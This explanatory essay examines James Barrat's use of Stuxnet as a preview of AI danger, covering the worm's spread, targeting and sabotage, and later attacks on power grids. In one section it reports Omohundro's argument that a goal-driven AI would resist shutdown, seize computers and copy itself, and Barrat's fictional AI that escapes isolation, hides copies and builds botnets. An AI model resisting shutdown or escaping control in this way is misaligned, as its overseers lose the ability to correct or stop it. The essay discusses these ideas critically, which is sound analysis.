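# James Barrat on Stuxnet and Cyberwarfare as a Preview of AI Danger

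## What was Stuxnet, and why does it appear in a book about AI?

James Barrat is an American documentary filmmaker and author. His profile at Macmillan Speakers, his lecture agency, lists films for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS on subjects including Herod's tomb and the Ebola virus. In October 2013 he published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, a book for general readers based partly on interviews with AI researchers. A second edition came out in 2023, and he returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Intelligence Explosion*.

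*Our Final Invention* is about what happens if AI catches up with people and then overtakes them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Barrat argues that AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to improve AI would soon become superintelligent. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. According to Macmillan's summary of the book, human-level AI could be as little as a decade away and would have survival drives much like our own. Stuxnet appears in chapter 15 of 16, "The Cyber Ecosystem" (pages 244 to 264 of the first edition). It was a fixed program, not an AI. Barrat uses it as an example of software that had already broken machinery and escaped its makers' control, and argues that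 AI will make such software far more dangerous.

Stuxnet is malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers against their owners' wishes. It is a worm, meaning that it copies itself from one computer to another, and it targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Most malware harms computers or the data on them, but Stuxnet's payload (the part that does the damage, not the part that spreads it) acted on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. The journalist Kim Zetter, in July 2025 testimony that the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *Fully Operational* (2026), called it the first known malicious code designed to cause physical destruction in this way.

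### The plant

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall rotor, fast enough to separate the isotope that sustains nuclear fission from the rest. Iran's model, the IR-1, is based on a European design from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control security, described it as obsolete and never reliable. Langner (2013) explained in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran made up for the poor machines by using many of them. The plant ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. When a machine began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it so that the others could keep running.

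Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant, put the normal failure rate at up to ten percent a year. So the rotors were easy to break, and a few more broken ones would not have looked strange. This also makes it hard to say how many Stuxnet broke.

### Getting into a plant with no internet connection

The control computers at Natanz had no link to the internet, but engineers program industrial controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. Stuxnet got in through these computers and the USB sticks that engineers carry around with them.

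The worm had two main versions. The earlier one, active by late 2007, spread only inside project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. Someone had to bring it to the right machine, and Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers needed an insider to do so. The 2009 version could copy itself over local networks and through USB sticks, even to computers without the Siemens software. Langner took this as a sign that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant, or that other contractors had installed the part of the system the attackers now wanted to reach.

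The newer worm relied on zero-days to spread. These are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so no repair exists when an attacker first uses one. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien, analysts at the American security company Symantec, counted four of them, all in Microsoft Windows, in their *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). The attackers had also obtained digital certificates belonging to two hardware companies, which let parts of the worm pass as legitimate software. Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers had worked on it for about six months, not counting testers and managers.

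Each copy of the worm kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Using the logs in the samples it collected, Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations, between June 2009 and May 2010. All five had a presence in Iran. In one case the worm infected its first computer only twelve hours after its makers compiled it.

The attackers could send updates to infected computers that were online, but they could not count on reaching their target machines. The worm therefore had to carry everything the sabotage required, including the rules for when to act and when to do nothing.

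### Recognising the target

The worm had strict rules for when to attack. On each new computer, it checked for the Siemens programming software. If it found the software, it checked for a particular model of Siemens controller, and then for at least 33 frequency converters attached to that controller. These are power supplies that set the speed of a motor, and they had to come from either or both of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The motors also had to run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second) for about 13 days before the first attack. If any of these conditions wasn't met, the worm might keep spreading, but the payload stayed inactive.

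Much of the evidence that this describes Natanz comes from one number. After an attack, one part of the code returned the motors to 1,064 hertz. In 2008, before the worm was public, an official had given exactly that figure for the IR-1 to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows Iran's nuclear programme. The match is hard to attribute to chance. However, the Institute's David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, could not confirm that the plant used converters from either manufacturer. The IAEA did not know which ones were there.

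### The sabotage

The earlier version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could not get out, until two hours had passed or the pressure had reached about five times its normal level. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), it affected six of the 18 cascades in a module, perhaps because a larger loss would have made the operators suspicious.

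The later version changed the speed of the centrifuges. The IR-1 normally turns at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. The worm commanded the motors to run at up to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. At that speed the wall of the rotor moves at 443 metres per second, and the aluminium tube can withstand only about 440 to 450. About 27 days later, the worm commanded the motors to slow to 120 revolutions per minute, then return to normal after fifty minutes. As a rotor slows down and speeds up again, it passes through speeds at which it vibrates and can break. Slowing also lets the separated isotopes mix again, which undoes the enrichment.

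These are the speeds in the commands, which the machines may never have reached. Albright and colleagues pointed out that fifteen minutes might be too short to reach the top speed, and that in the slow phase the motors might have dropped by less than 200 hertz from 1,064 before the attack ended.

Meanwhile the screens in the control room showed nothing wrong, though published accounts differ on how the worm did this. In the familiar version, which Zetter repeated in 2025, it recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators during both kinds of attack. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. By his analysis, only the pressure attack used a recording, a 21-second loop. During the speed attack, the worm suspended the controller's own program, so the last normal speed stayed in memory and on any display that read from it. Langner's explanation is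 more convincing because he gives a technical reason (the smaller controller in the speed attack could not have run the playback routine) and because a centrifuge's speed is supposed to be constant, so a frozen number would have looked normal.

Engineers would have had trouble finding the fault. When they inspected the program on a controller, the worm removed its own code from what they saw. If they loaded a fresh program, the worm infected that too.

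Langner and Zetter both conclude that the attackers wanted gradual damage rather than a single crash. The speed attack left the plant's protection system running, although the older code could already interfere with it. Zetter says the purpose was to gain time for diplomacy.

### Discovery and spread

VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. The newer version was much easier to notice than the older one because it carried several zero-days, which anyone in the antivirus business would find obviously unusual. Someone had uploaded a sample of the older version to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no one had understood what it was.

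Researchers first thought Stuxnet was a spying tool meant to steal industrial designs, because it searched for Siemens software. In August 2010 Symantec reported that the worm could change the code on industrial controllers and hide the change. Sabotage then became the leading explanation.

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest spread over more than 150 other countries. Zetter speaks of "millions" of machines but adds that nobody knows the exact number. Symantec's figure is a minimum because the company counted only computers that could contact the worm's control servers, and Iran seems to have blocked that traffic in late August. Whether a spread on this scale means that Stuxnet was out of control is disputed.

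The worm checked the date before installing itself and would not infect any more computers after 24 June 2012. The older version had a stop date of 4 July 2009.

### How many centrifuges?

The usual estimate that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who worked from the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports. In November 2009, Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed. The next report, in February 2010, showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module. Those 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 broken centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the total.

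The claim that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges is an inference, though the timing fits. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", but that Iran had caught it before it did any harm. Within a week, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad contradicted him by admitting to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. The obvious alternative explanation is bad manufacturing. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* lists it as a serious possibility, along with faults in the plant's control system, and gives an estimate of about 2,000 centrifuges broken since 2007 from all causes. Albright and colleagues also considered poor parts, but could not see why machines with a basic defect would have run for so long before failing together.

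The Institute grew more confident with time. In December 2010 it called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation", though questions remained. By October 2011, in *IR1 Centrifuge Performance* (2011), it stated without qualification that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 machines. Langner still called the outcome unclear in 2013, because nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers the worm had infected. Estimates therefore range from Ahmadinejad's unspecified "limited number" to about 1,000, and the upper figure is a good estimate based on circumstantial evidence.

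Even if Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges, its effect on Iran's programme was modest. Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, though it stayed well below what the machines should have produced. In a February 2011 update quoted by Iran Times, the Institute judged that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not stopped the uranium stockpile from growing. It added that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack might be harder than commonly thought.

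### Who made it

The code does not establish who made Stuxnet. Symantec found a few possible clues in it, such as a number that could be read as a date in Iranian history, but warned against drawing conclusions from them because attackers like to shift blame onto others.

Public knowledge of Stuxnet's origins comes from newspaper reporting. On 1 June 2012, David E. Sanger reported in The New York Times, in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), that the worm belonged to an American operation code-named Olympic Games, which began under President George W. Bush and was accelerated on President Obama's orders. Citing participants in the programme, Sanger named the developers as the US National Security Agency and a secret Israeli unit. Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick of The Washington Post, citing officials, reported much the same in *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli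 Experts* (2012). Two newspapers with their own sources make a strong case, and few people in the field doubt it. Still, thirteen years later, the trade publication CyberScoop cited "independent reports" when attributing the operation to the two governments.

Barrat could draw on all of this reporting and the Symantec dossier, but the two fullest accounts came out after his book. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge*, which the security expert Bruce Schneier called the definitive analysis (*More on Stuxnet*, 2013), appeared in November 2013, a month after *Our Final Invention*. Zetter's history of the operation, *Countdown to Zero Day*, followed in 2014.

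## What does Barrat argue from Stuxnet?

Barrat's argument starts from something that had already happened, a program breaking machines in one plant, and ends with AI attacking systems on which millions of people depend. It has five steps:

1. Software alone can destroy machinery.
2. An attacker can exchange the target, for instance for part of the power grid.
3. Stuxnet's makers could not keep control of it.
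4. A long power cut would stop fuel, deliveries and food, and the financial system is vulnerable too.
5. AI will make such software more capable and easier to obtain.

The numbering is not Barrat's. Steps 1 to 3 and the power cut in step 4 follow a reader's summary of the Stuxnet chapter, posted on the geology blog Mountain Beltway as *Our Final Invention, by James Barrat* (2017). The point about finance comes from Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Our Final Invention*. Step 5 rests mainly on what Barrat has said in interviews.

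### From centrifuges to the power grid

The damage at Natanz is the evidence for step 1, so step 2 is the first that needs an argument. According to Mountain Beltway's summary, Stuxnet searched for the centrifuges and left everything else alone to stay hidden, but someone could make the target a vital part of another system, such as the "smart grid", an electricity network that relies on computers to match supply with demand. This assumes that the worm can be separated into a general method for getting into industrial computers and a payload written for one plant. If so, an attacker who copies the method only has to write a new payload.

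Others had made the same point before Barrat. In 2011 Scientific American called Stuxnet a "dispiriting blueprint" for a rogue state or terrorist group that wanted to attack civilian infrastructure.

Barrat's book also says that Stuxnet cut the cost of a terrorist attack on the American grid to "about a million dollars", according to a passage readers copied into Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*. The passage appears there without a speaker or a calculation, so it may be an interviewee's guess. The figure is not absurd for programming alone, since ten programmers, the high end of Symantec's guess, would cost a million dollars for six months at $200,000 a year each. But this leaves out the testers, the zero-days, the insider and the detailed knowledge of the plant, which were probably the hard part.

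A US Army War College monograph, *Cyberterrorism After Stuxnet*, disputes the idea behind the figure. According to the monograph, terrorists already had plenty of motive and opportunity, and modest means, but had not carried out a major cyberattack because it was not worth the cost to them. It argues that Stuxnet had not changed this, but allows that attacks could come in the long term if costs change. Barrat expects this to happen because of AI.

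### Losing control of a weapon

According to Mountain Beltway, Barrat argues that people managed Stuxnet badly even though their only opponents were other people, and that an AI smarter than its makers would be harder to manage.

Losing "control" of Stuxnet could mean two things. The worm copied itself onto computers that had nothing to do with Natanz, and its makers lost their monopoly on the technique because anyone with a copy could study it. The lost monopoly matters more to Barrat's argument because it means other people could change the worm's target.

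The reviewer also repeats the book's claim that Stuxnet was being traded on the black market, but gives no seller, buyer or price. A copy seems unlikely to have been worth much by 2013, because antivirus companies had been collecting samples for three years. The payload was useless against anything except a plant like Natanz, so a buyer would have been paying for an example to learn from.

Barrat had a better-placed source on the vulnerability of American systems. Shortform mentions his discussions with an unnamed former senior US defence official, who may have been William Lynn. Lynn was deputy defence secretary until 2011 and voiced a very similar worry while in office. In PBS's *Is the U.S. Prepared for Battle in Cyberspace?*, he said that harmful cyber tools did not take enormous resources to develop. He feared that the ones nations already had would eventually reach terrorist organisations,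 which would not hesitate to use them. He did not cite a case where this had happened.

### What a long power cut would do

In step 4, the loss of electricity stops the pumps at petrol stations. Trucks then run out of fuel, groceries no longer reach the shops, and people starve. The Mountain Beltway reviewer was surprised by how vulnerable he was, and told Barrat in an interview the next day that he was thinking of stockpiling food.

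These effects all depend on how long the power is off. Shops have some stock and trucks have some fuel in their tanks, so a cut of a few hours would cause none of them. An attacker would have to keep the power off, either by attacking repeatedly or by breaking equipment that takes a long time to replace. Stuxnet suits Barrat's purpose better than most malware would because it broke machines, rather than just switching them off and leaving engineers able to switch them on again.

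### The Flash Crash

Barrat's example for the financial system is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell as much as roughly 9 percent on the day. According to Shortform's account of the book, AI systems caused the crash by exploiting price movements that last a few milliseconds, and the trading was too fast and interconnected for people to supervise.

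The American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave a more ordinary explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The market was already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

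High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster even though there were hardly any real buyers left. The fall then spread from futures to individual shares, a few of which sold for a cent. Another automatic rule, the exchange's safeguard, halted the slide in the futures by pausing trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices began to rise.

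The selling program, at least, was hardly artificial intelligence. It followed one crude rule, which people had chosen badly.

In 2015 American authorities accused a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year, though how much his orders mattered is disputed. Sarao was trying to move prices for his own profit, and nobody is known to have set out to crash the market.

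A crash without an attacker can show that automated systems may fail together, in a way none of their designers intended and faster than people can intervene. This is good evidence that finance is fragile, but much weaker evidence that someone could bring down the financial system on purpose. An attacker would need to know in advance what would trigger a crash, and would need the damage to last longer than half an hour.

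### What AI would add

Stuxnet's makers had to plan the whole attack in advance. An AI program that could work out for itself what it had found and what to do about it would need much less preparation. It might also allow attacks by people who could never have built Stuxnet.

Barrat himself states step 5 in general terms. In a Smithsonian magazine interview soon after the book came out, *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he predicted "A.I.-related mistakes and criminal applications" on the way to human-level AI. The book-summary service SoBrief is more specific. It attributes to the book the idea that today's cyberattacks foreshadow those of advanced AI, and lists possibilities such as malware that adapts to avoid detection, though the service may have added some of these itself.

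A specialist gave a similar warning before Barrat's book appeared. In June 2012 Enn Tyugu, of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, told the centre's annual conference that "intelligent cyber weapons" might be on the way and would be hard to control. He added that their users would have practically no way to prove them safe by formal methods, which use mathematics to establish what a program can do. The news agency AFP reported the speech in *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* (2012).

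Tyugu also warned that defensive programs built to counter malware like Stuxnet would have to act on their own in hostile networks and might start a conflict themselves. This is closer to the Flash Crash than to Stuxnet, since the harm would come from automated systems reacting to events without anyone having planned it. But Kenneth Geers, an American cyber defence expert, told the same conference that propaganda was still the most powerful weapon in cyberspace.

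### Misuse, and AI with goals of its own

Throughout the book, Barrat describes two dangers. People may use AI as a weapon, or AI may attack systems to pursue its own goals. Macmillan Speakers includes both in its description of the book, as the weaponisation of AI in an international arms race and the annihilation of mankind by superintelligent machines. Allison Berke, who reviewed the book for the US Air Force's Air and Space Power Journal, also identifies both. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, she summarises Barrat as saying that superintelligent AI may serve the goals of America's adversaries, and will probably resist or get around whatever controls its designers build in.

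When Smithsonian magazine asked Barrat what was new in his thinking, he said that others had long warned about machines more intelligent than people, but he was adding that people would also misuse AI before it reached that level. His examples were the US National Security Agency's mining of phone and internet records and the development of weapons that select and kill targets without human approval. He also expected this misuse to lead to the danger from more intelligent machines, with the most advanced AI going into weapons that would eventually turn on their owners.

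Stuxnet is a clear precedent for misuse because people chose the target and wrote a program to damage it. The program had no goals of its own in any meaningful sense, so Barrat needs a separate argument for the danger of an AI pursuing its own goals. He takes that argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

Omohundro claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal will develop four drives without anyone programming them in: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In the passages quoted on Goodreads, the system develops these drives by avoiding "vulnerabilities", Omohundro's word for predictable problems that would stop it from achieving its goal.

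Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess. If the robot understands its own situation and chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most success at chess, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to take over more computers, since extra computing power would improve its play, and to copy itself in case one machine fails. Omohundro concludes that without special precautions such a robot would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

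Barrat further argues that a system with resources to spare might attack things that could later become threats, including people. His opening chapter tells the story of the Busy Child, a superintelligent AI that its makers keep isolated from the internet. Once it escapes, it hides copies of itself in data centres and builds botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. An AI with its own goals therefore uses the same methods as people who write malware, and it could also exploit the weaknesses that Stuxnet exposed.

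The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, discussing the book in The New Yorker in October 2013, questioned whether such drives are inherent in goal-driven systems, because the AI of the day showed no sign of them. He conceded that machines' goals could change as they became smarter, and thought Barrat was right to raise the issue. That concession greatly weakens his objection, because Omohundro was writing about systems that understand what being switched off would mean, and no program in 2013 came close to that.

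A more awkward question for Barrat is how literally an advanced AI would take its instructions. A February 2014 review on the Bayesian Investor Blog discussed this, also using chess. If the AI's goal is simply to output moves that lead to checkmate, turning the planet into computing hardware might help, but the result may be different if the goal involves asking a human arbiter who won. "Human arbiter" is hard to define in ordinary software, but a system clever enough to take over the world might be clever enough to understand it. The reviewer thought either outcome was possible, and complained that Barrat, like most people on both sides, picked the answer that suited him without asking why others disagreed.

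The same reviewer thought the book's weakest claim was that AGI might become superintelligent within hours, and wanted more attention to the possibility that this would take years. A slower timetable would strengthen Barrat's point about misuse, because criminals and governments would have more time to use AI as a tool while it remained below or near the human level.

### What to do about it

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, praised Barrat's book on Scientific American's blog network but found it "quite weak" on solutions, which he said took up only about half a chapter. Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cites his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which features heavily in the book. He was less certain than Barrat that disaster was coming, but thought even a small chance deserved serious attention.

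Baum saw two options, designing safe AI or not designing dangerous AI, and suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading "might not be a bad place to start". That is one of the few proposals from either man that directly concerns the systems in Barrat's examples. The remedies Barrat gave Smithsonian magazine were all for AI developers. He wanted an international body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for their experiments. He also mentioned Omohundro's plan to use provably safe AI to help build the next generation. None of these proposals would make a power station harder to break into. Berke concluded that the difficulty of securing digital tools is clear without imagining a destructive superintelligence.

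### Barrat since 2013

Barrat repeated the prediction about malware in 2017, in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat*. He said the weaponisation of AI had begun, with autonomous robots and drones in laboratories, and that "intelligent malware is on its way". He expected the military to develop some of this malware. In his view, the armed forces had lost the best programmers to companies like Google and Facebook but had plenty of money.

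He had also come to expect AGI sooner. Several years earlier he had polled AI developers, whose average date for AGI was 2045. He now expected it in about 2030, and possibly as early as 2025, because of progress in neural networks. He thought AGI would probably come from machines that could program better than people. This would apply to malware too, since malware is a kind of program, but he did not make that connection in the interview.

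The 2023 edition of *Our Final Invention* has a new preface and, according to the contents list on Perlego, keeps the Stuxnet chapter in the same place. SoBrief quotes a line that must come from this edition, because it concerns GPT-3 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023. In that line, Barrat points out that many of the models' skills were unplanned, and he lists writing computer programs first.

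Barrat had become more pessimistic by the time of *The Intelligence Explosion* in 2025. Publishers Weekly's review of the book quotes him saying he doesn't "think we're going to make it". The review highlights the book's warnings about propaganda, bias, lost jobs and a superintelligence that destroys humanity, but doesn't mention cyberattacks. The reviewer found few other points of view in the book and judged that it "frightens more than it convinces".

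## Does the record of Stuxnet and later cyberattacks support him?

### The Aurora test

In March 2007, three years before the discovery of Stuxnet, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory proved step 1, that software alone can destroy machinery. They sent commands that wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator in three minutes. Zetter's *The True Story of the Computer Worm*, an extract from *Countdown to Zero Day*, describes the machine lurching, throwing out bolts and bits of rubber, and finally pouring black smoke.

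The attack, known as Aurora, exploits the fact that a generator connected to a grid has to turn in step with it. The engineers opened the circuit breaker between the two, let the generator drift out of step, and closed the breaker again, so the grid wrenched the rotor back into step. According to EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, they did this repeatedly until the mechanical stress broke the generator.

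Zetter attributes the damage to "twenty-one lines of malicious code". Joe Weiss, an engineer who later worked on defences against Aurora, says there was no malicious code. In Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), he cites the test's designer, who said the team added no software to the protective relays, the devices that trigger breakers to open. They used suitable settings on the existing relays and a laptop to reclose the breaker at the worst moment. Weiss's version is probably right, given his source. It is also more worrying, because a software patch can't fix the weakness. He says only two utilities took part in the programme to install protective hardware.

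In December 2014, Germany's federal office for information security reported a case outside the laboratory, in which hackers got into a steel mill's network and left staff unable to shut down a blast furnace properly. Schneier (2015) drew attention to the report in *Hacking Attack Causes Physical Damage at German Steel Mill*. The office never named the mill and gave few details. Aurora and the steel mill would be enough to support step 1 even if Stuxnet had broken no centrifuges.

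### A payload built for one plant

Step 2, changing the target, is harder to defend. Stuxnet's payload stayed inactive unless it found the right controllers and motors, and its makers could write it only because they knew Natanz in detail. The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on similar centrifuges at its Dimona nuclear complex. To attack a power station instead, someone would have to redo the most difficult part of the work by learning which controllers the station uses, what normal operation looks like, and which commands would break something before the protection equipment reacts.

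The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet was evidence against all three parts of what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis. The thesis holds that the internet gives weaker countries an advantage over stronger ones, that attack is becoming easier and defence harder, and that attackers can ignore threats of retaliation because nobody knows who they are. Lindsay replied that two strong states had used Stuxnet against a weaker one, and that turning code into a weapon had been so complicated that attack looked harder, and defence more feasible, than people assumed. He also argued that cyberattacks appeal most to states when deterrence is working, because a state that fears open war will look for something milder. This last point fits the account of the operation's origins in Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025),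 in which President Bush wanted a third option besides supporting an Israeli air strike and relying on diplomacy.

Lindsay also thought Stuxnet cost far more than the "about a million dollars" in Barrat's book. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, his 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, he cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than the worm but left out the staff and equipment that the American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had, so it could be higher or lower than Stuxnet's true cost.

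The attackers were also cautious. Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords and known flaws that nobody had repaired, yet the attackers settled for slow damage. Lindsay inferred that they feared being caught. The attack depended on stealth, which limited the harm it could do, since a catastrophic breakdown would have exposed it.

Lucas Kello, Lindsay's opponent in the exchange, thought that scholars who looked only for war were missing the danger. In his view, cyberattacks expand the range of harm that states can do to each other short of war. Lindsay answered that if attackers had such an advantage, there should have been more major attacks by then. He knew of only one that had damaged physical infrastructure, Stuxnet, but he was writing a few months before the steel mill report came out.

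Barrat's argument applies well to whoever builds such a weapon first. It applies less to the people who copy one, and he was mainly worried about them.

### The black market and the leaked tool

The claim that criminals were trading Stuxnet probably goes back to a Sky News report of November 2010. According to The Hacker News (2010), Sky reported "hard evidence" that well-financed criminals had the worm, but did not specify whether they had its source code, which is much easier to adapt, or just a copy of the finished program. An IT security consultant to the British government told Sky that someone could use the worm to shut down power stations and the country's transport network.

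David Harley of the security company ESET, writing on WeLiveSecurity (2010), called the black-market report a "sorry dishrag of a story" and said it was full of red herrings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Eset security research fellow says Stuxnet reporting is OTT* adds that he doubted the worm had much market value. He also asked whether traffic lights used high-speed frequency converters too. No publicly known attack since has used a Stuxnet bought from criminals, so Barrat should not have relied on the story.

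Barrat didn't need that argument. BetaNews' *Stuxnet is a gift to criminals and nation states with malicious intent* (2012) made a better one, that any malicious code becomes available to everyone once someone uses it. A different American tool became a clear example in 2017.

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a program that used a flaw in Windows to break into computers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. On 12 May a worm called WannaCry began using it to spread, encrypting the files on each computer and demanding about $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The American and British governments blamed North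 Korea.

WannaCry fits step 2 because it combined one party's method of getting in with another party's payload. It also counts against Lindsay, because a poor and isolated state benefited from work that only a rich one had been able to do. But encrypting files works the same way on any Windows computer, whereas the method for breaking a turbine depends on the particular turbine.

Industroyer, which Russian hackers used in Ukraine in 2016, comes closer to a weapon that can be reused against other industrial targets. According to Fortune (2026), it opened circuit breakers by using the grid's own communication protocols. Many utilities share such protocols, so an attacker can adapt this kind of payload to another grid with less work than Stuxnet would need. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders caught a new version before it could cut any power. Step 2 is therefore partly right. Attackers can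 easily reuse each other's tools for getting in, and they can adapt some industrial payloads, but an attack that breaks machinery still takes a lot of knowledge about the specific site.

### Spread and damage

Step 3, the loss of control, could mean that a worm spreads further than its makers intended or that it does damage they did not intend. Stuxnet probably did the first. Moody reports in *Stuxnet's Infection Of Chevron Shows Why 'Weaponized' Malware Is A Bad Idea*, citing an interview in The Wall Street Journal, that the oil company Chevron found the worm on its computers in July 2010. A Chevron manager told the Journal he doubted that the American government "even realized how far it had spread". A reader commenting on Moody's post quoted a company spokesman from the same Journal article as saying that the worm had not adversely affected Chevron. Other readers pointed out that cleaning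 infected computers takes time and money. Nobody has shown that Stuxnet broke a machine outside Natanz.

Even the spread may not have been an accident. The New York Times reported in 2012 that a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz, but BetaNews said many antivirus researchers found this "quite laughable". Their doubt was reasonable, because the worm's makers had designed the later version to copy itself from computer to computer. They had also given it a stop date, which suggests that they expected some copies to spread beyond Natanz.

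NotPetya is much better evidence for Barrat. On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence sent it out through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. It looked like ransomware but had no working way to restore files after payment. Using EternalBlue and passwords it found on infected computers, it spread from Ukrainian offices into the worldwide networks of foreign companies. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

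NotPetya had nothing like Stuxnet's long list of conditions for attacking. Its makers targeted Ukraine by first spreading it through Ukrainian software, but once inside a network it damaged whatever it could reach. Most of the harm fell outside Ukraine, though it is unknown whether the makers foresaw what would happen to Maersk and did not care.

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer has an explanation for the contrast. As Aanonsen summarises his work, a cyberattack involves trade-offs between speed, intensity and control, so improving one tends to weaken the others. Stuxnet's makers kept a good deal of control, but their operation was slow and its effects were modest. NotPetya was fast and very destructive, but its makers had little control over who suffered.

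*Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) calls Stuxnet "quasi-autonomous" and compares it to a fire-and-forget weapon, which needs no guidance after launch. NotPetya was autonomous in the same sense, but people had fixed the goals and rules of both programs, and neither program could change them. NotPetya's makers lost control of the consequences even though the program did just what they had written, much as a land mine works without its owner and harms the wrong people. Barrat's claim that a smarter AI would be harder to manage also requires a system that can find ways around the limits its makers set.

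### Attacks on power grids

The grid attacks since Barrat's book test step 4, the long power cut. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had stolen staff passwords months earlier and used them to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations, while operators watched the cursors on their screens move without them. The hackers then wiped computers and jammed a call centre with calls. Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours.

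A year later, on 17 December 2016, Industroyer shut down a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for roughly an hour, and again engineers restored it manually. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays, so that switching the power back on in a hurry might damage equipment. A programming mistake made that part of the attack fail.

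On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold in Poland, attackers struck more than 30 of the country's wind and solar farms and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the software built into controllers, which cut remote communication with the grid operator, but the farms kept producing electricity. Security software at the plant blocked malware that would have wiped its computers.

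In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that attackers had also reached a smaller plant that heats 50,000 people's homes and had shut down its steam turbine. They got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any device on it contact any other, a common arrangement in Poland. The staff reacted quickly and no one lost heating. CERT Polska attributes the December attacks to a group that, according to The Hacker News (2026), has links to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos blame a different group.

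The largest blackout of 2026 attributed to hackers happened in Caracas on 3 January, during the American raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that a cyberattack had cut the power and that the hackers were able to restore it within minutes. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* adds that some areas near the military base had no power for up to 36 hours.

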